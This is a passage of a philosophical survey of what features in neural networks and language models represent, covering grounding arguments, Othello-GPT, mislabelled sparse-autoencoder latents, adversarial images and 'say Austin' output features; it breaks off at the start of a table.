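Here *d* is the number of entries in each vector, and a higher score lets more information pass between the two tokens. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that this operation gives the rest of the computation access to information that was only implicit in the relations between activations. Recurrent networks compress what they have read into one hidden state and have no operation for comparing embeddings. Mallory concludes that transformers have several kinds of vehicle, including directions and the distances that attention heads compute. Mallory also concludes that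 they have several formats. For example, some ways of numbering tokens are purely nominal, because the relations among the numbers mean nothing.

Attention makes a transformer causally sensitive to some relations, but not all. A head compares queries and keys that it computes with its own learned weights, so the relation it responds to need not be the distance a researcher has measured. It also compares only tokens in the same text, so if a prompt mentions Oslo but not Rome, no head compares the two.

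Mallory and Maley disagree about whether this kind of use is part of what makes a representation structural. Maley holds that structural and analogue representation are the same thing. A thermometer represents one magnitude by another, and a greyscale photograph does the same in more dimensions, using positions to represent positions and shades to represent brightness. Maley treats what a system computes from the representation as a separate matter. Mallory replies that an analogue representation becomes structural only when computations use the relations between vehicles to work out relations between the things they represent. However, Mallory accepts Maley's argument for homomorphism over isomorphism, because there is no reason to forbid two vehicles from having the same content.

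If the points on the month circle represent months, Maley could call them a structural representation because of how they are arranged. Mallory would also require an operation that uses the distances between them, for example to work out that January is closer to March than to June. Maley says the terminology does not matter much, but Mallory's usage has an advantage for interpretability because it makes "structural representation" a testable claim about the computation.

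Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, also defines a representation's format by the operations a system can perform on it and what those operations leave unchanged. A picture of a graph contains the same information as a graph in a computer program, but it does not support the same operations, such as adding an edge and having its nodes appear automatically. Klein argues that transformers support at best a linear format, like an ordered list. If so, a language model could contain all the information in a map without having a representation that works like a map.

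## Text statistics or the world

Suppose that a direction in a language model is active whenever the text is about Paris. There are at least four things it might represent, from nearest to the model's input to furthest away:

- the token "Paris"
- a pattern of use, in which expressions such as "Paris" and "the French capital" tend to occur near "Seine" and "Louvre"
- what people believe about Paris
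- the city

The token is easy to rule out, because a direction that responds to "the French capital" and to the city's name in Japanese, but not to "Paris Hilton", doesn't represent a string of letters. The other three are harder to separate because they normally vary together. What people write about Paris depends on what they believe about it, and most of those beliefs are true.

The kinds of evidence discussed so far therefore fit several answers. If the direction's activity correlates with the city being the topic, it probably correlates at least as well with the pattern of use, since the model receives only words and never the city. If ablating the direction stops the model from completing "The Louvre is in" with "Paris", the model may have lost a fact about a museum or a fact about which words go together. Paris's vector may be closer to Lyon's than to Tokyo's, but the names are also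 closer in text. This is the distality problem again, because writers and their sentences come between the city and the feature.

### The octopus argument

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that a model trained only on text cannot get beyond it. As Williams retells it, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself, much as the other would have done. When the islander telegraphs about coconuts, she is referring to coconuts. The octopus has no experience of them and no way to connect them to the signal. Applied to representation, the argument is:

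1. The octopus has access only to signals and the statistical relations among them.
2. To represent coconuts, it would need something that connects the signals to coconuts.
3. Statistical relations among signals don't provide this connection.
4. Therefore the octopus doesn't represent coconuts.
5. A model trained only on text is in the same position as the octopus.
6. Therefore its internal states represent, at most, formal properties of language.

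Bender and Koller asked whether such a system could understand language, which is a different question from what its internal states represent. Williams thinks the thought experiment raises a similar problem for both questions.

The third premise is the most doubtful. The islanders mention coconuts partly because the islands have coconuts, so the signals carry some information about the islands. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a causal chain runs from cats to text about cats, and from there to a model's activations. They add that a state can represent something that never causes it. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

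In another part of the story, an islander invents a catapult and describes it by telegraph. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that the octopus carries information about the catapult if it can predict what the islanders will say about it. They find it unclear whether the octopus has internal states that stand for the catapult and affect its predictions, whether any such states mirror the catapult's structure, and whether any selection process favoured tracking it. But they object to the idea that the octopus couldn't represent a catapult even in principle. Scientists form hypotheses about microscopic things from their visible effects, and a clever enough octopus might form hypotheses about the source of its signals in the same way.

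These questions come from a broader survey by Goldstein and Levinstein, which collects five conditions from the main theories of representation. A system's internal states should carry information about the world and have come to do so through a selective process. They should also affect the system's behaviour, support recognisable patterns of reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions.

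One of their examples is a 2022 study in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3, a text-only model, grids of 0s containing a single 1, along with labels for where the 1 was. After examples that used only northerly or easterly directions, GPT-3 could correctly label positions to the south and west. It also adapted when they rotated the grids. GPT-3 had learned relations among direction words from text, and these matched the relations among positions well enough that a few examples let it connect the remaining words to positions. An octopus that had learned the islanders' vocabulary this well might need to see only a few objects before it could connect many other words to the objects they refer to.

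The survey makes a good case that language models represent something, but a weaker one about what they represent, because a feature that represents only facts about text could meet most of the conditions. It could carry information about word use, affect the output, mirror the statistics of language, and have developed these properties through training on word prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves say that interesting questions remain about what in the world these models represent.

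### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the general difficulty the vector grounding problem, after the symbol grounding problem that Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Harnad asked how the symbols in a classical AI program could mean anything apart from what people take them to mean. We can ask the same question about the vectors that language models compute with.

In the version published in February 2026, they answer that a state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must stand in a suitable causal or informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying this information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies.

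On the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the world influences what people write, so training on their text gives a model indirect links to what they write about. People also depend on indirect links. In an earlier preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been in direct causal contact with it. They accept that models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend entirely on such links.

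Williams is more doubtful about such links, because people often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This matters less for lasting facts, since a letter written in Tokyo a decade ago can still be good evidence of where Paris is.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two separate arguments. The more straightforward one concerns fine-tuning:

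1. Developers fine-tune chatbots to give accurate answers, among other things.
2. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.
3. Some internal states help to produce accurate answers because they carry information about the world.
4. Fine-tuning preserves those states for that reason.
5. Therefore they have the function of carrying information about the world.

Their other, more tentative argument concerns text prediction alone. A model may predict a text more easily if it tracks whatever produced the text. Although training rewards only correct predictions, it could then favour internal states because they track that source. They think this is most plausible in domains with strict formal rules, such as board games.

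On this account, giving a model a camera doesn't automatically help it represent the world. The preprint describes a hypothetical model that learns to predict complete recordings of what people see, hear, feel and do. This model would richly connect words, sights and movements, but like a language model, it would learn only to continue recordings of how others interact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent robot models whose training includes actions, since some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot change the world in the right way.

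### Models that learn a board from lists of moves

Othello-GPT, which learned only from lists of moves, is the standard example of text prediction producing a model of something other than text. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. For example, the third move in the list F5, D6, C3 flips the disc on D4 from white to black, although D4 does not appear in the list. Keeping track of such changes helps in predicting legal moves reliably.

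Goldstein and Levinstein use the model as their main case study. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it in 2023, and their probes misclassified a square only 1.7% of the time. As in the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, the model's predictions changed to match an edited board, even when no legal sequence of moves could have produced that board. Li and colleagues also chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model did just as well on those games as on the others, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

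According to The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models*, researchers at the University of Copenhagen later trained seven language models on Othello moves, and all of them developed internal representations of the board, whether or not they had previously been trained on ordinary text. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on pictures of the board as well as moves. It predicted moves better than models trained without pictures, and its internal representations were more robust to irrelevant changes in the input. Pictures therefore seem useful for learning the board, but not necessary.

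However, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 analysis suggesting that Othello-GPT computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. In the same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that neural networks could do well on existing tests for world models and still have incoherent internal models, including of city maps.

Even if Othello-GPT tracked the board perfectly, it would be a poor test of whether a feature can represent something beyond text. The moves determine the position, so the disc on D4 cannot change colour unless the list of moves changes. "The disc on D4 is black" is therefore true in exactly the same cases as some complicated description of the list. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello are essentially a language in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't. If a computer generated the games, there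 may never have been a physical board.

In a 2024 study, Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences produced by processes with hidden states, where the same visible sequence could come from different states. The activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, in the geometric arrangement that theory predicted. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to support the idea that models form hypotheses about the sources of their text. The study shows that training a model to predict tokens can lead it to encode information about their hidden source. But the ideal estimate of a hidden state depends only on the visible tokens, so one could still describe the activations as summarising the text.

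### Accurate answers and approved answers

The fine-tuning argument rests on the assumption that training for accuracy rewards true answers. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disputes this, arguing that fine-tuning shifts what features represent from co-occurrence statistics towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of a model's outputs.

Suppose people rate 1,000 answers for accuracy and have true beliefs about 980 of the questions. A model that always matches the facts will get 980 good ratings, while one that always matches the raters' beliefs will get 1,000. Training therefore favours answers that match the raters' beliefs in the 20 cases where those beliefs are false.

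Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the reward still depended on the truth in nearly every case, and that selection often works through an imperfect intermediary. A frog's visual system responds to how flies look, but few people conclude that it represents only appearances. However, unlike a frog, which gets no food from swallowing a pellet, a model gets the full reward for a false answer that its raters believe. Raters who look things up will make fewer mistakes, but the reward will still depend on what they conclude. The fine-tuning argument is stronger when the reward does not depend on people's opinions, for example when a computer runs a model's code and checks whether it works.

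The paper argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least when it comes to understanding, without having states directed at the world. If so, a model's good answers about Paris are weaker evidence for content about Paris than they appear.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves genuine selection but questions what it selects for. A frog that tracks flies badly goes hungry, so its states are tested against the same world they represent. A language model is trained on text and rewarded for producing appropriate language, by a standard that comes from human raters. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is derived from the raters rather than its own.

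Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. A frog's fly detector stops firing when the fly is removed. Real fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but no fire controls its activations now. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model still outputs suggestions to step outside for fresh air. He compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

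The comparison seems to count against him, because a map of Earth still represents Earth when someone takes it to Mars. The settlers' model would be out of date, which is possible only if its states were about something. His other main example is a photograph of a cat. He thinks no one would say the photograph refers to the cat, even though the cat caused it and it preserves the cat's structure. Goldstein and Levinstein use a photograph to illustrate the opposite view. A picture of one identical twin represents that twin and not the other, although it resembles both equally, and causal theories can explain why.

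Cojocariu has a better reply about testimony. Someone who reads about uranium isn't coupled to it either, but that person first learned words like "cat" by encountering cats, and a language model has no such encounters to build on. He thinks grounding is something living things achieve, and that they already have a felt engagement with the world before they learn to speak. On that view, no amount or kind of training on text would be enough. This requirement is much stronger than those of most theories of content, and people who don't share his starting point have little reason to accept it.

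### If Poland's capital moved to Kraków

To find out whether a feature represents text, beliefs or the world, we need a case where they differ. In Williams's example, Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first. Most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does a language model that nobody has retrained.

Suppose a language model has a feature that is active when it processes questions about Poland's capital, and later layers use this feature to arrive at "Warsaw". Then suppose Poland moves its capital, but people continue to believe and write that it is Warsaw. Nothing inside the model has changed, but its answer is now wrong if its task is to identify capitals. The answer is still right if the task is to predict the most likely next word. Similarly, the feature misrepresents if its content is that Warsaw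 is the capital, but it is still correct if it represents what people usually write or believe.

| Theory | Content of the feature | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, with a learning period | Fits the usage, the belief and the fact | Undetermined |
| Asymmetric dependence | The wording of the prompt | Correct |
| Functional role | The fact, if the role extends to the world; otherwise unclear | Wrong, or undetermined |
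| Etiological function, text prediction only | Usually the usage | Correct |
| Etiological function, fine-tuned for accuracy | The fact, or the raters' belief | Wrong if the fact, correct if the belief |
| Deployment function | The fact in a chatbot that answers questions; the usage in a predictive keyboard | Wrong in the chatbot, correct in the keyboard |
| Structural correspondence | Whichever set of country–capital pairs explains the model's success | Depends on the task |

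Dretske's theory leaves the answer open because Warsaw was the capital throughout training. Whenever the feature was active, it was certain that Warsaw was the capital, that people believed this and that they usually wrote it. Fodor's theory bases content on how the causal links depend on one another now. Once the weights are fixed, moving the capital would affect the feature only if someone changed the prompt, so the feature's link to Poland depends entirely on its link to words.

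On functional-role theory, the answer depends on what else the model does with the feature. If the model also uses it to answer where the Polish parliament sits and where to find foreign embassies, that role fits a fact about a capital better than a habit of completing one sentence. But the role inside the model would be the same if the pattern concerned only how people write about Poland. On Buckner's forward-looking theory, the answer depends on when training resumes. Text from the first few weeks would confirm "Warsaw", while text from a year later would probably correct it.

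The etiological theories disagree about fine-tuning. Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that human feedback selects against inappropriate answers because of what they mean. On this view, the feature in a fine-tuned model could be wrong about Poland. If *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is right, the feature represents what people believe and will remain correct until they hear the news. A complete description of the network would not settle this disagreement, because it concerns which difference between good and bad answers explains why training kept the feature.

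Williams also warns against inferring a feature's content directly from the model's overall task. A model trained only to predict text might still represent the true capital as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the right answer and then change it. In that case, the feature would be wrong about Poland even while the model predicted text successfully.

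We can test this without waiting for a capital to move. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Williams's proposed experiment could therefore match a layer's vectors either to the real capitals or to the cities most often mentioned with each country. Success would mean giving true answers for a model fine-tuned to be accurate, but only predicting probable words for one trained on prediction alone. The 2023 experiment that shifted models' activations for cities measured success by true answers, although neither model had been fine-tuned on human feedback. By Williams's reasoning, it tested the models on a task they had never been trained to do.

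## Error, partial detection and wrong labels

A model's features can seem wrong even when the world hasn't changed. A feature labelled "dog" fires on a wolf, or stays silent when the input is about a dog. The feature may have misrepresented the animal, but it is also possible that somebody gave it the wrong label. There are at least four possible diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | What it implies about the wolf | Evidence that would favour it |
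|---|---|---|
| The feature misrepresents | It represents dogs and is wrong about the wolf | Later layers treat the wolf as a dog, and the output is worse for it; training favoured the feature because of its effects on dogs |
| Its content is broader or narrower than the label | It may represent canines, and be right | Another description predicts its firings and silences on new inputs better, and its effects suit that description |
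| It has several contents | It represents dogs in some contexts and wolves in others | Later layers respond to it differently in those contexts |
| It represents nothing | It is neither right nor wrong | No description predicts when it will fire, and changing it affects the output no more than a random change does |

Some of these can be true together. A feature that represents canines can still misrepresent a fox.

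Because of the disjunction problem, correlations alone can't show that a feature misrepresents. *Use and usability* points out that even prism glasses that turn everything upside down leave the amount of information in someone's visual states unchanged. The requirement that a representation be capable of error doesn't help either. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a test that theories of content must pass, not as something that determines what a state represents.

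### Checking the label

It makes sense to check the label first, because many labels are wrong. In 2023, OpenAI published labels that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored best in OpenAI's own evaluation. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the words and phrases that its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of those on which the neuron fired. They call these figures the label's precision and recall, but the two names swap if we treat the neuron as a detector of the labelled concept. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for Wednesday but not for Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

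These labels had scored well because OpenAI's evaluation used only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 10,000 does, the chance is 1 − 0.9999⁵, or about 0.05%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

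*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 18 ways of scoring labels and found that many common ones fail simple sanity checks, including any that looks only at the strongest activations. On those passages, "animal" may be as accurate a label for a dog unit as "dog". *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of language models that predict the results of clinical trials, measured how much difference weaker activations make:

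| Candidate vehicle | Labels that passed on the strongest activations | Labels that passed with weak activations included |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 46% | 25% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% |

The harder test also separates latents from random directions better. Latents passed it about six times as often as random directions did, compared with about twice as often in the easier test.

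When a label fails to predict what activates a latent, a different label sometimes succeeds. Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE latents, described one latent as responding to web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that text written to fit this description did not activate the latent at all, while text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. The latent's content is therefore probably narrower than its original label, and we need not suppose that the latent misrepresents most web development as something else.

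Other latents may not deserve any label. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 random latents from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google. For 155 of them, the text that activated them most had no coherent pattern. The labels were accurate for 23 of the other 45 and inaccurate for 22. The 155 are obvious candidates for representing nothing, though some may have several contents or respond to a pattern that people cannot name.

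Interventions with a suitable control could help to decide whether a latent represents something. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) examines attempts to stop models from leaking personal information by suppressing SAE latents. It compares these interventions with random ones that affect the text's coherence to a similar degree, since almost any disturbance might reduce leaks. If ablating one of the 155 latents had no more effect than a matched random change, there would be little reason to think it represents anything.

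### Silent where it should fire

A latent can also have a plausible label and miss much of what the label covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked the model to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

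People who did not know which passages had activated a latent rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate it as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. This rules out unsuitable passages or a badly worded label as the explanation for the failures, but a latent could still have a narrower content that neither the people nor the language model noticed.

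Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one systematic cause of such gaps. They prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words and examined its activations with SAEs. Latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the model could name the first letter and a linear probe could read it from the activation. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activated instead.

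Latent 1085's direction included a small component of the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. On "short", ablating it had a far larger effect on the model's preference for S over other letters than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

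Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption" and trace it to the way SAEs learn. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the activation for "short" contains one unit of each. An SAE could reconstruct this activation with two latents, each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but training penalises total activity, so it favours the single latent. The "starts with S" latent must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include that direction twice. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

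Latent 6510 does not fire on "short", although the word starts with S. The SAE's training favoured this, so on an etiological theory it is neither a malfunction nor a misrepresentation, and the latent's content is narrower than its label, "starts with S". The "starts with S" direction in the model's own activations is present on "short", as it should be, and the model spells the word correctly. The label may therefore be correct if we take the vehicle to be this direction rather than the latent that led researchers to it.

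Absorption doesn't explain every case in which a latent unexpectedly fails to activate. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun with those still active after adjectives were added before it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but the adjectives typically turned off 20–60% of the noun's latents. The pattern was similar in SAEs designed to reduce absorption. In the middle layers, roughly 60% of the latents that turned off had been detectable earlier in the computation, so the model may already have used some of that information before the layer being studied.

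### Coffee, coffins and exposure

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a latent for Llama 3.1 8B that was labeled "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin". They gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with text about a coffin. With strong negative steering on the latent, it avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket".

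If the latent represented coffee and had fired by mistake in the funeral story, suppressing it should have removed some inappropriate hint of coffee. Instead, suppressing it removed the word "coffin" but left the object in the story. This suggests that the latent's content is the string "coff", which is broader than the label because it covers "coffin" and narrower because it excludes other words for coffee. A different latent, from an earlier layer, also responded to coffee in German and Japanese, so it can't represent just that string.

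In another of their examples, a latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on exposure in photography. It could simply represent the word "exposure". But negative steering made the model's advice about chemical experiments focus less on protection, so it affected a topic and not just a word. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the latent combines several concepts, the label is wrong or the steering failed.

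Sorting the latent's activations into groups would not be enough to show that it has several contents. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that clusters the text that strongly activates a feature and writes a description for each cluster. This may well describe the feature better than a single label, but the researcher chooses the number of clusters beforehand, so getting three clusters is not evidence of three contents. It would be stronger evidence if later layers used the latent to predict "camera" in one context and "radiation" in another.

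### Adversarial images

Adversarial images make it especially hard to tell misrepresentation from a wrong label. These images have been altered too slightly for people to notice, but the changes cause a network to misclassify them. Suppose such a change makes a unit labeled "dog" fire on a picture of a cat. The unit may be misrepresenting the cat as a dog, or it may be correctly detecting a pattern that is common in pictures of dogs and that people ignore, in which case the label is wrong.

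In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images until a network misclassified them, then trained a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels. For example, a cat that the first network took for a dog was labelled a dog. The new network classified ordinary images much better than chance. It must have learned from patterns in the altered images that really do go with dogs, since the animals in those images did not match their labels.

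Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by using slightly overlapping directions. Suppose the dog direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each of 50 others. Adding 0.2 of each of them to the activation raises its component along the dog direction by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, even if the image contains nothing typical of dogs. In toy models, changing the superposition changed how robust the network was, and training for robustness changed the superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis report only the effect of robustness training on superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes the errors is weaker there.

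If the dog unit fires because of interference, it is natural to say it misrepresents, since the picture contains neither a dog nor a pattern that goes with dogs. If it fires because of a pattern that does go with dogs, producer-based and consumer-based theories disagree. Every layer has done the calculation that training gave it, so nothing inside the network has malfunctioned, and only the input is unusual. Harding calls such an environment "uncooperative" and notes that theories like Neander's usually deny that it leads to misrepresentation. On such a theory, the unit correctly represents the pattern, just as the unit that responded to collars correctly represented the cat's collar. On a consumer-based theory, it misrepresents because there is no dog.

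The same disagreement applies to the wolf, which may have the kind of fur and muzzle that the earlier layers learned to detect. A producer-based theory risks implying that a trained network rarely misrepresents anything. A network's weights don't deteriorate as a frog's brain can, so the clearest malfunctions would be cases where someone had corrupted or edited the weights. A consumer-based theory can also attribute ordinary wrong answers to misrepresentation, and these are usually the errors interpretability researchers want to explain.

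### Tolerating indeterminacy

Perhaps we don't always have to choose a single content for a state. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that teleosemantics can accept some indeterminacy, where one state has several candidate contents at once. For example, the frog's state can represent both a speck, roughly as Neander holds, and an insect, roughly as Millikan holds, because both help explain why its ancestors' snapping succeeded. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its state is correct about the speck but wrong about the insect.

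These candidates help to explain different things. The frog's state is a better sign of a speck than of an insect, but snapping makes more sense if there is an insect. Similarly, *animal with this kind of fur and muzzle* may explain what makes the dog unit fire, while *dog* explains what later layers do in response. When the unit fires for a wolf, the first content would be true of the wolf and the second false. This is different from representing dogs in some contexts and wolves in others, because the unit has both contents every time it fires.

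One objection is that representing something correctly means representing it truly, and truth doesn't come in degrees or respects. Bergman replies that simple states like the frog's may be correct or incorrect without being true or false. Even a sentence might express several propositions, each simply true or false, though Bergman concedes that this would make it harder to explain how we can call a sentence true.

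A more serious objection is that the theory allows too many contents. The image on the retina also helps explain the success of the frog's ancestors, but hardly anyone thinks that the frog represents its own retina. Bergman doesn't decide whether to accept this content or narrow the theory. For the dog unit, the equivalent is the pattern of pixels that normally makes it fire, and the unit would rarely be wrong about that. As Bergman formulates the theory, a content also qualifies if the conditions for past success entail it. A dog's presence entails that there is a dog or a teapot, so *dog or teapot* would qualify too, unless we allow only natural categories, a restriction that Bergman considers legitimate. Even then, if we said that a network gave a wrong answer because a feature misrepresented the input, we would have to specify which of the feature's contents was wrong and show that this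 one explains the answer.

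## Features that promote an output

The dog unit is active when something in the input resembles a dog, so we naturally describe it by what activates it. Other features are easier to describe by what they make the model do. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, researchers found features that raise the probability of "Austin" as the next token, and labelled them "say Austin". Such a feature might be an instruction to say "Austin" or a prediction that "Austin" comes next. It might also cause the model to say "Austin" without representing anything.

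### Two directions of fit

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Someone can use a list of groceries as a shopping list or as an inventory of what is already in the bag. If milk is on the list but not in the bag, the mistake is in what was put in the bag when the list is a shopping list, and in the list itself when it is an inventory. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The shopping list has directive content, and the inventory has descriptive content.

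Millikan defines both in terms of functions:

- A vehicle has **directive content** if it has the function of guiding its consumers to bring about a certain condition. The content is satisfied when that condition comes about.
- A vehicle has **descriptive content** if its consumers, guided by it, can do their job in the normal way only when a certain condition holds. The content is true when that condition holds.

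A belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help someone stay dry only if the umbrella is there. A desire for rain tomorrow is directive even though nobody can act on it, because a vehicle can have a function that it rarely or never performs.

We can know what a feature is about without knowing its direction of fit, which is whether it represents how things are or how the system aims to make them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* points out that it matters a great deal whether a system believes that an earthquake has happened or has one as a goal. A thermostat arguably represents temperature in both ways, since it registers that the room is at 60 degrees and aims for 70.

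### Representations that do both

When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. According to Millikan, the call both describes food as being there and directs the chicks to come and eat. The two contents can fail separately. The description is false if there is no food, even if the chicks come, and the directive is unsatisfied if the chicks ignore a true call.

Millikan calls such representations pushmi-pullyu, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She thinks they are more primitive than a description combined with a command, because the chick doesn't have to work out what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat. Human intentions may be a special case in which the two contents coincide. Someone's intention to catch the noon train guides their actions and also lets them plan the afternoon assuming they will be on it.

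Millikan wants to leave room for purely descriptive beliefs and purely directive desires. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that her theory can't:

1. A state is a representation only if it stands between a producer and a consumer with suitable functions.
2. The consumer has the function of producing certain effects, and some condition explains how it has normally managed to do so.
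3. The state describes that condition.
4. The state has the function of making the consumer produce those effects, which is all that the pushmi-pullyu account requires for directive content.
5. Therefore every representation necessarily has both kinds of content.

This also undermines a major reason for accepting the account. It seemed to explain where pure commands come from, since evolution could start with states that both describe and command, and later separate the two functions. If the theory makes that separation impossible, we might as well say that simple representations only describe.

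One reply is that a state has directive content only if it is tied to a particular response. A belief about an umbrella can lead to many different actions, so it directs none of them. Artiga answers with the example of beavers, which warn one another of danger by splashing the water with their tails. Suppose some beavers respond by hiding, others by running away and others by guarding the burrow. The splash still describes a predator, because each response was useful only when there was one. But to work this out, we must first identify the set of responses that selection favoured, and the splash then has the function of producing a response in that set. Artiga grants that the directive content of such a state may be much less determinate, and doesn't say whether we should give up the pushmi-pullyu account or revise the underlying theory.

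If Artiga is right, the dog unit also has directive content, such as making "leash" and "kennel" more likely, so directive content does not distinguish it from "say Austin". The two would differ in specificity. It is more informative to describe a vehicle by its condition when its many uses all depend on that condition, and by its effect when many triggers lead to that one effect. Haiku's features for "4 + 5" are of the first kind. By default they push the model to say "9", but when the problem is (4 + 5) * 3, they also contribute to the steps that lead to "27".

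### What a word embedding describes

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory argues that word embeddings, the vectors a model learns for words, are pushmi-pullyu representations whose descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. The algorithm is Word2Vec, from 2013, according to an abstract for a talk on the same project at Umeå University. Word2Vec is a relatively simple case because it has no attention heads or fine-tuning.

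One version of Word2Vec learns to predict a word's neighbours. It gives each word *w* an embedding *v* and each possible neighbour *o* a second vector *u*, and calculates

*p*(*o* | *w*) = exp(*u*ₒ · *v*_w) / Σ exp(*u*ₖ · *v*_w)

where the sum runs over every word *k* in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors so that words that really do occur near *w* get high probabilities.

On Mallory's view, the embedding for "dog" would describe a fact about text rather than about dogs, namely that the word often occurs near "leash" and seldom near "parliament". If we apply Millikan's definition of directive content, the consumer is the step that turns the embedding into probabilities, and the embedding directs it to give "leash" a high probability and "parliament" a low one. The description would be false if "dog" rarely occurred near "leash", while the directive would fail if a fault in the output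 step gave "leash" a low probability.

Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. For example, the embedding for "dogs" may share a direction with those for "cats" and "tables". The whole vector would describe the contexts of "dogs", while the shared direction might describe only something that plural nouns have in common, such as occurring after "these". Mallory adds that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of their contents. If adding the same vector takes "dog" to "dogs" and "cat" to "cats", the contexts should change similarly in both cases.

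Artiga argues that every representation is pushmi-pullyu on Millikan's theory. If so, embeddings are too, as long as they represent anything, which makes that part of the claim less surprising. The claim about what embeddings describe is more substantial.

### "Say Austin"

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method behind the "say Austin" features in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce what some of the model's layers add to the residual stream. They then traced how its features affect one another and the output on a given prompt. They labelled features near the input by what activates them and features near the output by the tokens they promote.

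For example, a small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital" and "Analytics" promoted "say DA_" features, which helped promote "say DAG". Reversing the sign of the features for either word weakened "say DA_".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They tested their account of how it does this by changing groups of features in Haiku itself:

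| Intervention | Effect |
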